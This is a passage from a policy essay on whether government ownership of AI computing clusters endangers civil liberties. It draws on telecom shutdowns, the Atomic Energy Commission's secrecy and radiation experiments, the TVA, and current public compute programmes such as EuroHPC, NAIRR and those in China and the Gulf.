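| Metering | The owner records each customer's calls and data use | The owner records how many chips each customer uses and for how long |
| Cut-off | The owner can disconnect one customer or all of them | The owner can do the same |
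| Visibility of customers | The owner knows who contacts whom, though encryption hides much of the content | The owner knows who rents the machines and may be able to inspect their work |
| Direct users | Often millions of people | Often a few developers or research groups |
| Moving abroad | Customers depend on a local connection | Customers may be able to move their data and models to another country |
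| Use by the owner | The network mainly carries other people's messages | The machines can also do new work for the owner |

Telecom companies and owners of compute clusters can both learn things useful to a government by metering usage, without reading any content. A telecom company can notice that a newspaper is sending unusually large files, and a cluster's owner can notice that a developer has begun a large training run.

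The owner of a computing cluster may be able to see the questions people send to AI models running on it, because a model normally has to process those questions in readable form. Some chips can hide data from the owner while processing it, but customers have to use that protection and trust it.

Cutting off a computing cluster affects people less directly than cutting off a phone network. People don't need a frontier training cluster to call each other about a protest, so a government that wants to stop the protest will turn to the phone network. But if a company runs a popular AI model on the cluster, switching it off could affect millions of people who have never heard of the cluster.

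Compute users can also switch to foreign providers more easily than phone users can. A newspaper that uses a small model could rent a few chips abroad within hours if it still had internet access. The developer of a frontier model could copy its files abroad too, but few foreign facilities would be large enough to continue the training, and their chips might already be in use. The ability to leave therefore protects small users best, but it doesn't protect citizens whose messages the government is searching on its own machines.

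The telecom studies are least informative about this last use, because a complete internet shutdown needs every provider to comply, whereas surveillance needs only one willing host. A hypothetical example with five equally large clusters illustrates the difference. It assumes that each private owner decides independently and that the operator of a state-owned cluster always complies.

| Chance that each private owner refuses | Ownership | All five cut off a customer | At least one hosts the surveillance system |
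|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | All private | 33% | Over 99.9% |
| 20% | State owns one | 41% | 100% |
| 90% | All private | 0.001% | 41% |
| 90% | State owns one | 0.01% | 100% |

If all five clusters are private and each owner refuses with probability q, the chance that every owner cuts off a customer is (1 − q)⁵, and the chance that at least one hosts the surveillance system is 1 − q⁵. If the state owns one of the five, the chance that every owner cuts off the customer becomes (1 − q)⁴, and at least one owner is certain to host the surveillance system.

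Owning one of five clusters adds little to the government's power to cut people off, because they can still use the other four. It adds much more to the government's power to carry out surveillance, but only if private owners would usually refuse to host it. If they nearly always comply, the government could have found a host anyway.

Companies do not decide independently, because one law or threat can apply to all of them. In the Republic of Congo, all three private providers complied with a single minister's order. A government with that much power over the private owners of compute clusters, through law or through pressure on AI companies, would gain little from buying its own cluster.

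## Two historical cases: US nuclear production and the Tennessee Valley Authority

Statistics on newspapers and telephone companies can show that state ownership and repression occur together, but rarely how one led to the other. Two industries that the US government has owned for decades left much more detailed records. From 1947 it owned nearly everything needed to make nuclear weapons, and since 1933 it has owned the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a regional electricity supplier. Nuclear production brought loyalty investigations, controls on publishing and medical experiments on people who had not agreed to them. The TVA forced thousands of families off their land and shut Black residents out of many of its benefits, though it censored nobody.

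### What the government owned after 1946

The US Army built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, Congress transferred the army's plants to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. The Commission became the only lawful owner of plants that made fissionable material, the enriched uranium and plutonium that bombs need. The only exception was for research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. The Commission also took ownership of all the fissionable material in the country and compensated the previous owners. Anyone who ran a private plant risked five years in prison, or death if they meant to injure the United States and the jury recommended it.

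The government's control extended beyond the property it owned. A mining company could own uranium ore but needed a licence to transfer it once mined, and inspectors could examine the company's deposits without its consent. Congress also ended patents on inventions useful only for weapons or for making fissionable material.

This is the situation Hayek described, limited to one industry. A physicist whom the Commission refused had no other supplier. Congress told the Commission to distribute enough material for "widespread independent research" where practicable, but the Commission had to take it back from anyone who used it in a way he had not stated in his application. A public agency that allocates computing time could impose the same condition, and a researcher who wanted to change her project halfway through would then need the agency's permission.

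### Secrets that no official had to declare

A document usually becomes secret when an official classifies it, but Congress made nuclear information secret by default. It defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, except what the Commission judged safe to publish. A new idea about bomb design was therefore secret as soon as someone had it, no matter who or where they were, and lawyers came to call such information "born secret". Passing on restricted data was a crime only if the person intended to harm the United States or give a foreign country an advantage, or had reason to expect either result.

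The Atomic Energy Commission could not employ anyone, except in an emergency, until the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had reported on the person's "character, associations, and loyalty". Contractors had to promise in writing to keep their employees away from restricted data until the FBI had reported on those employees too. A chemist employed by a private contractor could therefore lose his work because of his associations.

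The best-known victim was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. After the war he chaired the General Advisory Committee, nine civilians whom the president appointed to advise the Commission on science. In 1949 the committee opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, but President Truman ordered one anyway. In spring 1954 a three-member panel questioned Oppenheimer and other witnesses for four weeks about his left-wing associations and his advice on the bomb. The FBI had listened to his conversations with his lawyers and passed reports to the Commission. The panel found him loyal but recommended, by two votes to one, against restoring his clearance, and the Commission agreed.

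Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that the Atomic Energy Commission's 1954 decision against Oppenheimer had nothing to do with mishandled secrets. In 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer died, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm said that the process was flawed and broke the Commission's own regulations (Department of Energy, *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision*).

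Unlike Friedman's dissenter, Oppenheimer had a living the government could not take away, because he remained director of a private research institute in Princeton. But a single agency decided who could work on nuclear weapons, and other scientists who advised it could see that they might be excluded for giving unwelcome advice.

### The radiation experiments

Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the army's bomb programme, and then for the Commission, injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how fast the body gets rid of it, so that they could protect workers in the plants. Surviving records suggest that the doctors did not tell most of the patients what the injections contained. In Massachusetts, researchers from MIT fed boys at a state institution breakfast cereal containing radioactive tracers, with money from the Commission and Quaker Oats. The researchers invited the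 boys to join a science club and did not tell their parents about the radiation.

A committee that President Clinton appointed in 1994 investigated these and several thousand other government-sponsored experiments. Many used harmless doses, and their main wrong was the lack of consent. The Commission's secrecy powers were meant to keep bomb designs from foreign governments, but it also used them to protect itself. The committee found a 1947 Commission memorandum instructing staff to withhold documents about human experiments that might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits.

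Ownership contributed to the experiments because the Commission controlled the main supply of radioactive materials and gave preference to research and medical treatment in distributing them. It could have made consent a condition of supply. The Act required users to meet the Commission's safety standards but did not mention patients' consent. The Commission's general manager set out consent requirements in 1947, but few researchers seem to have heard of them.

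### A civilian commission, a joint committee and contractors

Congress placed restraints on this monopoly. The president appointed the five commissioners with the Senate's approval, for staggered five-year terms, and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Commission could make weapons only with the president's express consent, renewed at least once a year. Courts could review its decisions. A military liaison committee could object to them, but disputes went to the president, so the military could not overrule the civilian commissioners on its own.

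Congress also set up a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber, no more than five of them from the same party. The Commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and all bills on atomic energy went through the committee. Few congressional committees have had as strong a legal right to information from the executive branch.

These checks worked unevenly. Civilian ownership limited military control for a time. According to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the Commission kept almost the entire stockpile under Truman because officials feared that the military might use the weapons prematurely. From Eisenhower's presidency onwards, the armed forces had custody of nearly all of the stockpile, though they still needed presidential authority to use it. Congress had let the president direct the Commission to deliver weapons,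 so the Commission's ownership could not stop a president from moving them.

The joint committee restrained the Commission but did much less for people the Commission harmed. Its leading members wanted more weapons sooner, and they met largely in secret, so voters could not easily judge their work. William Borden, the committee's senior staff member until 1953, wrote the letter to the FBI that accused Oppenheimer of being a Soviet agent and set off the case against him. Close oversight by a legislature may not protect people if the legislature shares the agency's view of who is an enemy.

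Contractors ran most of the sites, among them the University of California at Los Alamos. This arrangement gave scientists an employer other than the federal government, but the Commission could inspect the work frequently and decide who saw restricted data. Using contractors also did not prevent the plutonium injections, most of which took place in university hospitals. A contractor running public compute would be a useful check mainly if it could refuse a task or report it to someone outside the agency, and the 1946 Act gave nuclear contractors neither right.

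### Private owners and the *Progressive* case

Congress relaxed the monopoly in two steps. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* allowed private companies to own reactors under licence, but the government kept title to the enriched uranium and plutonium in them, so utilities had to lease their fuel from the Commission. In 1964 Congress ended compulsory government ownership of that material. According to a note in the U.S. Code, the 1964 law left intact the Commission's powers to regulate nuclear materials and facilities.

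Private utilities came to own dozens of reactors, so decisions about civilian nuclear power no longer came from one owner. But the utilities still needed a licence from a single regulator, and weapons production stayed under government control. The Commission was also supposed to promote the industry it licensed, and this conflict of interest lasted for twenty years after private companies could own reactors because its mission had not changed. As EBSCO recounts, the Commission ran into trouble over safety and the environment, and Congress dissolved it in 1974 and gave regulation to a separate agency. By R Street's argument, a government that writes the rules for its own computing service would have the same conflict of interest.

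The secrecy rules also survived. The 1954 Act included new sections on communicating and disclosing restricted data, and on court orders against people about to break the law. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which Howard Morland had written from public sources and interviews. The Department of Energy, which had inherited the Commission's weapons work, said the article contained restricted data, and a federal judge temporarily barred the magazine from publishing it. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information, and the magazine published the article.

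The case came fifteen years after the government gave up its monopoly on owning nuclear material. Morland had no contract with the government, and neither he nor the magazine had used its laboratories or uranium. The judge's order rested on secrecy law, which Congress could have passed even if private companies had owned every reactor and bomb factory in the country.

The other harms are harder to sort, but each has a close relative in a place where the state owned no such industry.

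| Harm | What ownership added | Similar harm without it |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty investigations | Most nuclear work had only one possible customer | From 1947 Truman ordered loyalty checks across the federal civil service |
| The Oppenheimer decision | One agency controlled access to the whole field | Governments can withdraw clearances from staff of private arms companies |
| Radiation experiments | The Commission supplied materials and money | In the Tuskegee study, federal doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated |
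| The order against *The Progressive* | Nothing evident | The author and publisher were both private |

Secrecy seems to explain more of this record than public ownership does, and Congress and the courts tolerated so much secrecy because of the Cold War. But ownership also affected secrecy. The government had made itself the sole owner of an industry with one military customer, so few companies had a commercial reason to demand openness. Once Congress wanted private nuclear power, the Commission released large amounts of information on reactors because utilities needed it to build them. Private ownership thus probably reduced secrecy in the civilian half of the industry, but it did little in the military half, where the government remained the only buyer.

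### The Tennessee Valley Authority

The TVA also began with a military plant. During the First World War the government started building a dam and explosives factories at Muscle Shoals in Alabama. Kim recounts in *Why we need a TVA for AI* that the carmaker Henry Ford offered in 1921 to buy the factories and lease the dam, but Congress turned him down. In 1933 Congress gave the site to a new public corporation, the TVA.

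The TVA had an unusually broad regional charter to control floods, make the Tennessee River navigable, generate electricity, produce fertiliser and improve farmland across parts of seven states. Three directors appointed by the president ran it from within the region rather than from Washington. It sold its electricity wholesale, mainly to town utilities and farmers' cooperatives, which delivered it to homes. Because these local utilities held the household accounts, the TVA had little knowledge of any one household or power over it, and could not easily have cut off a critic's electricity.

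The TVA drove out its private rivals in the area. Wendell Willkie, who headed the largest of them, fought it in the courts and in the press, and sold his Tennessee business to it in 1939. The next year he ran for president against Franklin Roosevelt, who had created the TVA, and won about 45 per cent of the vote. Nationalising one region's electricity had not deprived the opposition of money or a platform. Friedman would have pointed out that Willkie's company had other subsidiaries and that he could also turn to the rest of American business.

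The TVA's reservoirs harmed the people who lived on the land they flooded. The first dam, Norris, displaced nearly 3,000 families, and by the mid-1940s the total had reached some 15,000. Landowners got compensation, but the law had court-appointed commissioners decide the price instead of a jury. Tenant farmers, who owned no land, generally got little or nothing. American states also give private railways and utilities the power of compulsory purchase, but the TVA took land for a whole valley at once, and the families had no rival developer whose offer they could use to bargain with it.

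### Selznick on the grass roots

The TVA's leaders answered fears of central planning with a doctrine they called grass-roots democracy, which meant working through the valley's existing institutions. The sociologist Philip Selznick did fieldwork there in 1942 and 1943, and his book *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) examines how the doctrine worked in practice.

Selznick found that the TVA had handed most of its farm programme to the agricultural colleges of the region's state universities. Their advisers were close to the American Farm Bureau Federation, which mainly represented better-off farmers. In return for influence over the farm programme, these groups defended the TVA's electricity business, which private utilities were trying to destroy. Selznick called this "cooptation", meaning that an organisation takes possible opponents into its decision-making to survive.

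The partners then changed what the TVA did. It had planned to keep a wide strip of land around its reservoirs public for recreation and conservation, but the agricultural group got it to buy much less, so private owners kept the shoreline. The same group worked against a federal agency that helped poor farmers and tenants. The fertiliser programme went through the white colleges and largely bypassed the Black ones.

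The TVA discriminated against Black people in the rest of its work as well. It barred Black families from Norris, the model town it built for workers at its first dam. It hired Black workers roughly in proportion to their share of the population, but mostly for unskilled jobs, and it segregated their housing. When investigators from the NAACP, the leading civil rights organisation, reported on this in 1934, TVA officials said they were respecting local custom.

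Hayek and Friedman feared a central authority that would impose its purposes on everyone. The TVA failed in nearly the opposite way, by ceding control to people who already held local power. Friedman preferred local government because residents can leave it, but a Black tenant farmer in Alabama in 1935 had few means of leaving, and a federal agency with firmer rules might have served him better. A public compute facility could fail in the same way if it came to be directed by a few large universities or defence contractors whose support it needed to secure its budget. Such a facility would not threaten free speech, but it would do little for the small users whom advocates of public AI want to help.

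Selznick mainly studied the TVA's farm programme, but electricity was its larger business and brought cheap power to many poor households. His account is strong evidence of how one part of a public body lost its independence, but weaker evidence about the TVA as a whole.

### The TVA as a model for AI

Recent writers cite the TVA in support of different proposals. Kim reports that advocates want the government to help manage computing capacity, electricity, data and some sensitive AI models. The Climate and Community Institute, a left-wing policy group, wants publicly owned computing, a federal power authority and the closure of private data centres it considers excess. The newsletter writer justinmc, in *Manhattan Projects Everywhere*, wants a new TVA to generate power but thinks the government should own no part of the AI companies. Stafford (2026), in *Federal Anchor Transmission*, likewise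 applies the New Deal model only to power stations and transmission.

The power-only versions would still give the state leverage over AI, because clusters need electricity. The TVA already has some of this leverage. According to Stafford, data centres accounted for 18 per cent of the TVA's industrial demand in 2025, and the TVA expects that share to double by 2030. xAI's Colossus cluster is in Memphis, inside the TVA's territory, but it runs largely on xAI's own gas turbines, so refusing it grid power would not necessarily stop it.

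It is hard for outsiders to follow how the TVA uses this position. WKMS's *Will utility bills rise from data centers?* (2026) describes a board meeting in August 2026 where directors changed the rates for data centres after seeing a single slide. The public learned that data centres would pay about 10 per cent more than they otherwise would, with an extra charge for loads above 5 megawatts, but not how the TVA had worked out that this would protect households from higher bills. The board asked no questions. It also advanced a plan that could double or triple the TVA's gas-fired capacity, and the pollution would affect people who never use the data centres.

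TVA directors depend on the president more than Roosevelt's talk of a flexible public enterprise suggested. The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy's *The Future of TVA* reports that President Trump dismissed board members, including the chairman, without an official justification, shortly after Tennessee's two senators criticised the TVA's leadership for building small nuclear reactors too slowly. The Alliance campaigns on energy policy and dislikes the senators' plans, but the dismissals are not in dispute, and by August 2026 Trump's appointees held a majority on the board. A president who wanted to favour or punish particular AI companies could start by choosing the members of a similar board overseeing public compute.

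Welton, Phillips and Luke (2025), in *Not Just Another Utility*, ask whether the TVA's disappointing record on clean energy counts against public ownership itself. They attribute the record to how Congress designed the TVA, and they think the design faults can be fixed, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Future of the Tennessee Valley Authority*. They may be right, but Congress has had since 1933 to fix those faults, and it would also create any new public computing authority.

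### How close the two cases come to compute

American democracy survived state ownership of both industries, but by the calculation used earlier for state-owned economies, two cases without a collapse are compatible with a collapse rate as high as 78 per cent. The two cases are also not independent. David Lilienthal helped run the TVA before he became the Atomic Energy Commission's first chairman, and in the mid-1950s the Commission's plants used around half of the TVA's electricity. Both institutions operated under courts, newspapers and elections that the government did not control. The cases can show that a particular mechanism is possible, such as an agency using secrecy to hide its own misconduct, but not what the same institutions would do in a country without such checks, or what a private nuclear weapons industry would have done instead.

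Which mechanisms matter for compute depends on which of the two a public cluster would resemble.

| Feature | Nuclear production, 1947–54 | TVA | Frontier training cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Automatic, by law | Low, though the board explains little | High among private developers for commercial reasons; no "born secret" rule |
| Users | The armed forces and approved researchers | About ten million people, through local utilities | Few direct users, but possibly millions who use the models |
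| Private rivals | Illegal | Bought out locally, common elsewhere | Own most AI compute |
| Military use | The main purpose | Indirect, as a power supplier | One use among many |

A public cluster that sold time to universities and start-ups would most resemble the TVA. Its most likely failures would be favouritism and capture, and users could compare its terms with private firms' terms. A cluster that trained models for intelligence agencies would be closer to Los Alamos. Its staff would need clearances, and people harmed by its models might never find out, like the patients who received plutonium.

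Because a cluster is easy to repurpose, officials could open one as a research service and later require security clearances for its most important work, without changing the owner or buying new chips. Private rivals would remain unless Congress also banned them from training large models, as it banned private plutonium plants in 1946. Such a ban would concentrate power more than the government's purchase of the cluster would.

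## Public compute now in operation

Most public computing facilities that take applications in 2026 serve researchers and small companies, who can rent computing from a private firm if a facility refuses them. Governments also own machines that outsiders cannot apply to use, and most of the documented surveillance is done on those.

### Programmes in democracies

Europe has the largest shared programme. EuroHPC, through which the EU and other European countries buy supercomputers together, has deployed 12 and oversees 19 AI factories (EuroHPC JU, *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). An AI factory is a public supercomputer suited to AI, along with data storage, training and staff who help users. The programme's governing board consists of the European Commission, 37 participating states and three private members (EuroHPC JU, *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories*,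 2026). EuroHPC's most powerful machine, JUPITER in Germany, is equivalent to about 24,000 H100 chips.

Britain's AI Research Resource mainly consists of Isambard-AI, a machine with 5,448 Nvidia chips at the University of Bristol, and a smaller one at Cambridge. ETH Zurich's national supercomputing centre in Lugano, Switzerland, runs Alps, a machine with 10,752 similar chips.

In the United States, the National Science Foundation runs the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers access to public and donated resources. The Department of Energy owns the country's largest public machines. Its Genesis Mission, launched under a presidential order in November 2025, is linking the national laboratories' computers and datasets into one platform for science and national security.

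India subsidises computing time without owning most of the machines. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) puts the budget of the country's IndiaAI Mission at about $1.14 billion. By late 2025 the mission had signed up private providers with about 38,000 chips, which start-ups and researchers rent at a reduced price.

California has not yet built CalCompute, its planned public computing cluster. A 2025 statute directs a consortium to design it and report by the start of 2027, but the state still has to find the money for construction.

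### China and the Gulf

China's government controls the country's three main telecom carriers, which also run large data centres, and Chinese cities own data centres of their own. At the end of 2024, China Telecom reported AI computing power of 35 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, equal to about 35,000 H100s, but spread over many sites. A national plan called "Eastern Data, Western Computing" links data centres so that work can move from the crowded east to the west. Sitaraman and Parek report that the government also wants to bring some of AI's economic benefits to the west.

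G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, is hard to classify as public or private. Its chairman is the UAE president's brother and national security adviser, and its shareholders include a sovereign wealth fund and Microsoft. It is building a one-gigawatt site called Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. Saudi Arabia's Humain is more clearly public because the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund owns most of it.

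Both Gulf companies depend on the United States government for access to Nvidia's most advanced chips. In November 2025 it approved exports of up to 35,000 of these chips to each company, on condition that the companies met security and reporting rules.

| Programme | Owner | Size | Who may apply | Who decides | Barred uses | What the operator can see | Rights rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
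| EuroHPC AI factories | EuroHPC, sometimes jointly with the host | Largest machine equals about 24,000 H100s | Researchers, companies and public bodies in eligible countries | EuroHPC for the EU's share of time, host countries for theirs | Military work, at least at the Bulgarian site | Usage and network traffic; stored data in some cases | EU data protection law (GDPR), AI Act |
| EU gigafactories (planned) | Private-led consortia | At least 75,000 or 100,000 H100s' worth each | Eligible European users for the EU's time; other customers after screening | Public buyers for their time, the consortium for the rest | Access that threatens EU security | Usage and the identity of end users | GDPR, AI Act |
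| UK AI Research Resource | Publicly funded; universities host it | Isambard-AI has 5,448 chips | UK researchers and companies | The science ministry and its research funder | Work outside the approved project | Usage and files on its storage | UK GDPR, Human Rights Act |
| US NAIRR pilot | Public agencies and private donors | No single machine | US researchers and teachers | The National Science Foundation, with reviewers | Depends on the provider | Depends on the provider | US Constitution, Privacy Act |
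| Department of Energy, including Genesis | Mostly the department | El Capitan equals about 44,000 H100s | Researchers, for the open-science machines only | The department, with expert panels | Work outside the approved project | Potentially everything; users waive any expectation of privacy | US Constitution, Privacy Act |
| IndiaAI Mission | Private providers | About 38,000 chips | Indian start-ups, researchers and public bodies | The IT ministry | Depends on the provider | Usage; files that users do not encrypt | Constitutional right to privacy; a data law from which the government can exempt its agencies |
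| CalCompute | Undecided | Nothing built | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | State and US constitutions, state privacy law |
| Alps | ETH Zurich, a federal institution | 10,752 chips | Researchers and partner institutions | The centre, with expert panels | Work outside the approved project | Usage and files on its storage | Swiss constitution and data protection law |
| China's state carriers | Majority state-owned groups | China Telecom has about 35,000 H100s' worth | Paying customers | The companies, under state plans | Content that threatens state power or national unity | Usage; data that the police demand | A privacy law with broad exceptions for the state |
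| G42 | Sovereign fund, a royal's company, Microsoft and others | One gigawatt planned at Stargate UAE | Commercial and government customers | The company, within US export conditions | Content that criminal law bans, such as mockery of the state | Usage; files that users do not encrypt | A data law that leaves out government data |
| Humain | Mostly Saudi Arabia's sovereign fund | 18,000 chips planned at first | Commercial and government customers | The company, within US export conditions | Content that harms "public order" | Usage; files that users do not encrypt | A data law with security exceptions |

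The uses of compute that a country bars seem to depend more on its politics than on who owns the chips. The Bulgarian machine's rules forbid weapons research, whereas the US government built El Capitan for it. Chinese law bans subversive content on both private and state-owned machines.

### How a start-up gets time on a EuroHPC machine

Suppose a small company in Lisbon wants to adapt an existing language model to search court judgments. It would proceed as follows:

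1. The company chooses a type of access. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls* lists three for industry: "playground" for newcomers, "fast lane" for medium-sized jobs, and "large scale" for projects that need more than 50,000 GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour.
2. For playground access, it fills in a short online form that explains its project and names one machine.
3. Reviewers check that the company is eligible and that the project will run on the machine. They take applications in order of arrival, without ranking them, and answer within two working days, according to EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025).
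4. If it passes, the company gets one, two or three months on the machine, free of charge.
5. The host sets up its account. At Vega, a machine in Slovenia, the user first returns a data protection form and sends a public key, a code that lets the computer recognise them, as HPC Vega's *EuroHPC Access* describes.
6. The company accepts the host's rules, uploads its data and submits its jobs to a queue.
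7. Afterwards it reports to EuroHPC JU on what it did and credits the programme in any related publications.

This procedure gives officials little room for favouritism because, as in Bergh's rule-based welfare programmes, they don't have to judge which applicant deserves more. A start-up that analyses government corruption should get the same answer as one that analyses football results.

Larger requests involve more judgement. A specialist group selects large-scale industrial projects, and scientists who want the largest allocations go through a six-month review. Political favouritism would therefore matter most for the applicants who need the most compute, though expert reviewers make it harder for a minister to intervene.

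Even the large-scale route starts at far less compute than frontier developers use. The example training run at the beginning, of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, would take about 350 million GPU-hours, or about 7,000 times the large-scale threshold.

### What the operator can see

*Discoverer Acceptable Use Policy (AUP)* (Kolev, 2026) allows PetaSC, the consortium that runs the EuroHPC machine Discoverer in Sofia, to collect information about its users and monitor their activity. PetaSC keeps each user's name and email address. It may record who connects to what and, where it considers this justified, read the content of network traffic. It does not routinely inspect stored data, but may do so if the law, a contract or a well-founded security concern requires it.

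Users can also see each other's project names and how much computing time each project uses. This hardly matters for most scientists, but a newspaper analysing leaked documents would reveal at least that it had a project, and perhaps when the project was active.

Users may not design weapons or work on military systems, and commercial customers must certify that their work is civilian. The rules do not mention policing or surveillance. An interior ministry that wanted to search private messages would still have to show that its work was lawful and matched an approved project. If it used the free research access, it would also have to publish its results, which would make secret surveillance difficult. The publication requirement may therefore protect citizens better than the ban on military work.

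PetaSC can cancel jobs, block access to data or exclude a user, and in urgent cases it can act without warning. Users can appeal under the procedures in their contract or call for applications. The European Data Protection Supervisor, an independent authority, oversees EuroHPC JU's own handling of personal data. These rules set out the protection users can expect, but they don't show how PetaSC has applied them.

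### Gigafactories

The EU's planned gigafactories are much larger than its AI factories, and private consortia will own them. Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) let EuroHPC either pay up to 17 per cent of the cost of a gigafactory's computing equipment and own that part for at least five years, or buy computing time of the same value. In July 2026 EuroHPC chose to buy time, as EuroHPC JU's *Call for Tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) sets out. National governments must at least match the EU's money. If they match it exactly, public bodies will get about a third of the computing time but will not own any of the equipment.

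The Commission and the governments that fund each gigafactory will nevertheless have considerable control over it through a public governance body. The consortium needs this body's approval to change the facility's ultimate owner or strategic purpose, or to admit customers from outside Europe who raise security concerns. The consortium must also screen all end users, including those who rent from a cloud company that has rented part of the facility.

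Gigafactories have looser rules on use than Discoverer and can host research with both civilian and military applications, under stricter security. The regulation requires EuroHPC's board to write rules for using the EU's computing time on security projects. EuroHPC JU lets member states decide how to use the time they buy. A national government could therefore give some of its time to its interior ministry without asking EuroHPC's reviewers, although courts and data protection authorities could still stop unlawful uses. The AI Act would not apply to systems built exclusively for national security.

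EuroHPC wants up to seven gigafactories in at least seven countries. Bids close in November 2026, selection is due in early 2027, and the sites should begin operating within 18 months of selection. Four must start with the equivalent of at least 25,000 H100 GPUs and grow to 75,000, while three must start with 40,000 and grow to 100,000. The EU's share of the funding for that growth depends on its next long-term budget.

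At full size, the seven sites would together have the computing power of at least 600,000 H100s. Dividing this capacity among seven countries makes it harder for any one government to control, but it also makes each site smaller than the largest private ones.

### Whether any public facility can train a frontier model

Epoch AI put the capacity of Colossus 2, xAI's newest large site, at about 946 megawatts in September 2026, slightly below its figure for Amazon's New Carlisle site. JUPITER draws about 16 megawatts when running a standard test at full speed, less than 2 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity.

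Power is only a rough measure because newer chips do more work per watt. The first Colossus used about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, so Colossus 2 could run at least 630,000 chips of that generation. The table gives estimates of how long each facility would need for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations if it did nothing else, based on this conservative figure and the earlier example's assumptions.

| Facility | Approximate size in H100s | Time needed |
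|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 5,400 | 7 years |
| Alps | 10,800 | 3.7 years |
| JUPITER | 24,000 | 20 months |
| El Capitan | 44,000 | 11 months |
| One large gigafactory (planned) | 100,000 | 5 months |
| Colossus 2 | At least 630,000 | 3 weeks |

El Capitan could in principle complete such a run within a year, but it would have to stop its nuclear weapons work, and private developers would have trained more capable models by then. None of the public facilities in the table can train a model that would be among the most capable when finished. The EU acknowledges this limit in its 2026 regulation, which describes even the best AI factories as suited mainly to "middle-range" models.

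Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre trained the Apertus model on Alps, a public machine, and released it in 2025 along with its training data and methods. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, which gives 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly an eightieth of the run in the table. China Telecom used its own facilities to train a model of similar scale, with 115 billion parameters.

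Two planned sites could be powerful enough to train frontier models. In October 2025 the Department of Energy announced Solstice, a machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Each chip is more than twice as fast as an H100, so Solstice could finish the same run in a little over two months. Stargate UAE, in Abu Dhabi, would be larger still. But both plans rely heavily on private companies. Nvidia and Oracle are the department's partners in Solstice, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate Stargate UAE. Whether either state could use its site to train its own frontier model would depend on contracts with these companies.

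### Documented effects on competition

Small public allocations have helped some new developers. Mistral, a French start-up, used Leonardo, a EuroHPC machine in Italy, while developing its first model in 2023, although it also rented compute from a private cloud company. Mistral has since become one of Europe's main AI developers, so public compute helped to add a competitor. The Finnish company Silo AI trained models on LUMI, a EuroHPC machine in Finland, but AMD, a large American chip supplier, bought the company in 2024.

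These are only two successful companies, and both also had private investors, so they might have grown without free computing time. Davies and Vipra found that most public programmes mainly serve researchers, which limits their effect on competition.

### Documented surveillance

The clearest case of state-controlled compute harming civil liberties comes from Xinjiang, where China has detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. Paul Mozur and Don Clark reported in the *New York Times* in 2020 that a supercomputing centre in Urumqi analysed surveillance footage for the authorities. Sugon, whose largest shareholder is a state research institute, ran the centre. *China's Algorithms of Repression* (Human Rights Watch, 2019) examined a police app connected to a regional surveillance system built by a subsidiary of a state-owned defence company. The system flagged people for lawful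 behaviour, such as using a lot of electricity or avoiding their front door.

State ownership or control gave the authorities willing suppliers, but Chinese police forces also buy AI from private firms, and the Urumqi centre used chips from Intel and Nvidia. This evidence shows that a government can use compute it owns or controls for repression, but not that private owners would have refused.

The best-known case in the Gulf concerns an app rather than a computing cluster. In December 2019 the *New York Times* reported that American officials considered the popular messaging app ToTok a spying tool of the UAE government. The Associated Press then found that G42 was the sole registered shareholder of the company behind the app. ToTok denied spying. Singh and Sengupta describe a UAE plan with Microsoft and G42's subsidiary Core42 to run government services with AI on a national cloud by 2027.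 If the allegation about ToTok is true, residents have reason to worry about who could search their records on that cloud.

Democracies have also used state-owned computers for mass surveillance. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that the agency had been collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that Congress had never authorised this. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2021 that Britain's bulk interception system had violated the rights to privacy and free expression. The agencies stored and searched the data on their own machines, so no cloud company could have refused to host the work, but they still needed private networks for much of the data.

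### Political allocation and exclusion

In 2025 the National Science Foundation cancelled more than a thousand research grants, many of them on diversity or misinformation, because they no longer fitted its priorities. A federal judge ordered it to restore grants to researchers at the University of California. The NSF also decides who gets computing time through NAIRR, and politics could lead it to withdraw that time because of a project's subject.

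Switzerland lost its EuroHPC membership for political reasons, not because its scientists had broken any rule. In 2021 it broke off talks with the EU on their wider relationship, and the programme's new rules ended its membership. Swiss scientists kept access to some older machines and had a Swiss supercomputer, Alps, so the exclusion did less damage than it would have done to a country without one of its own.

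Governments also allocate compute by region. New York State put its Empire AI computing centre in Buffalo, where hydropower is plentiful, partly to spread economic benefits beyond New York City. Such choices are ordinary politics and need not threaten anyone's freedom, but a government could use the same discretion to reward districts that voted for it.

### Where nobody has looked

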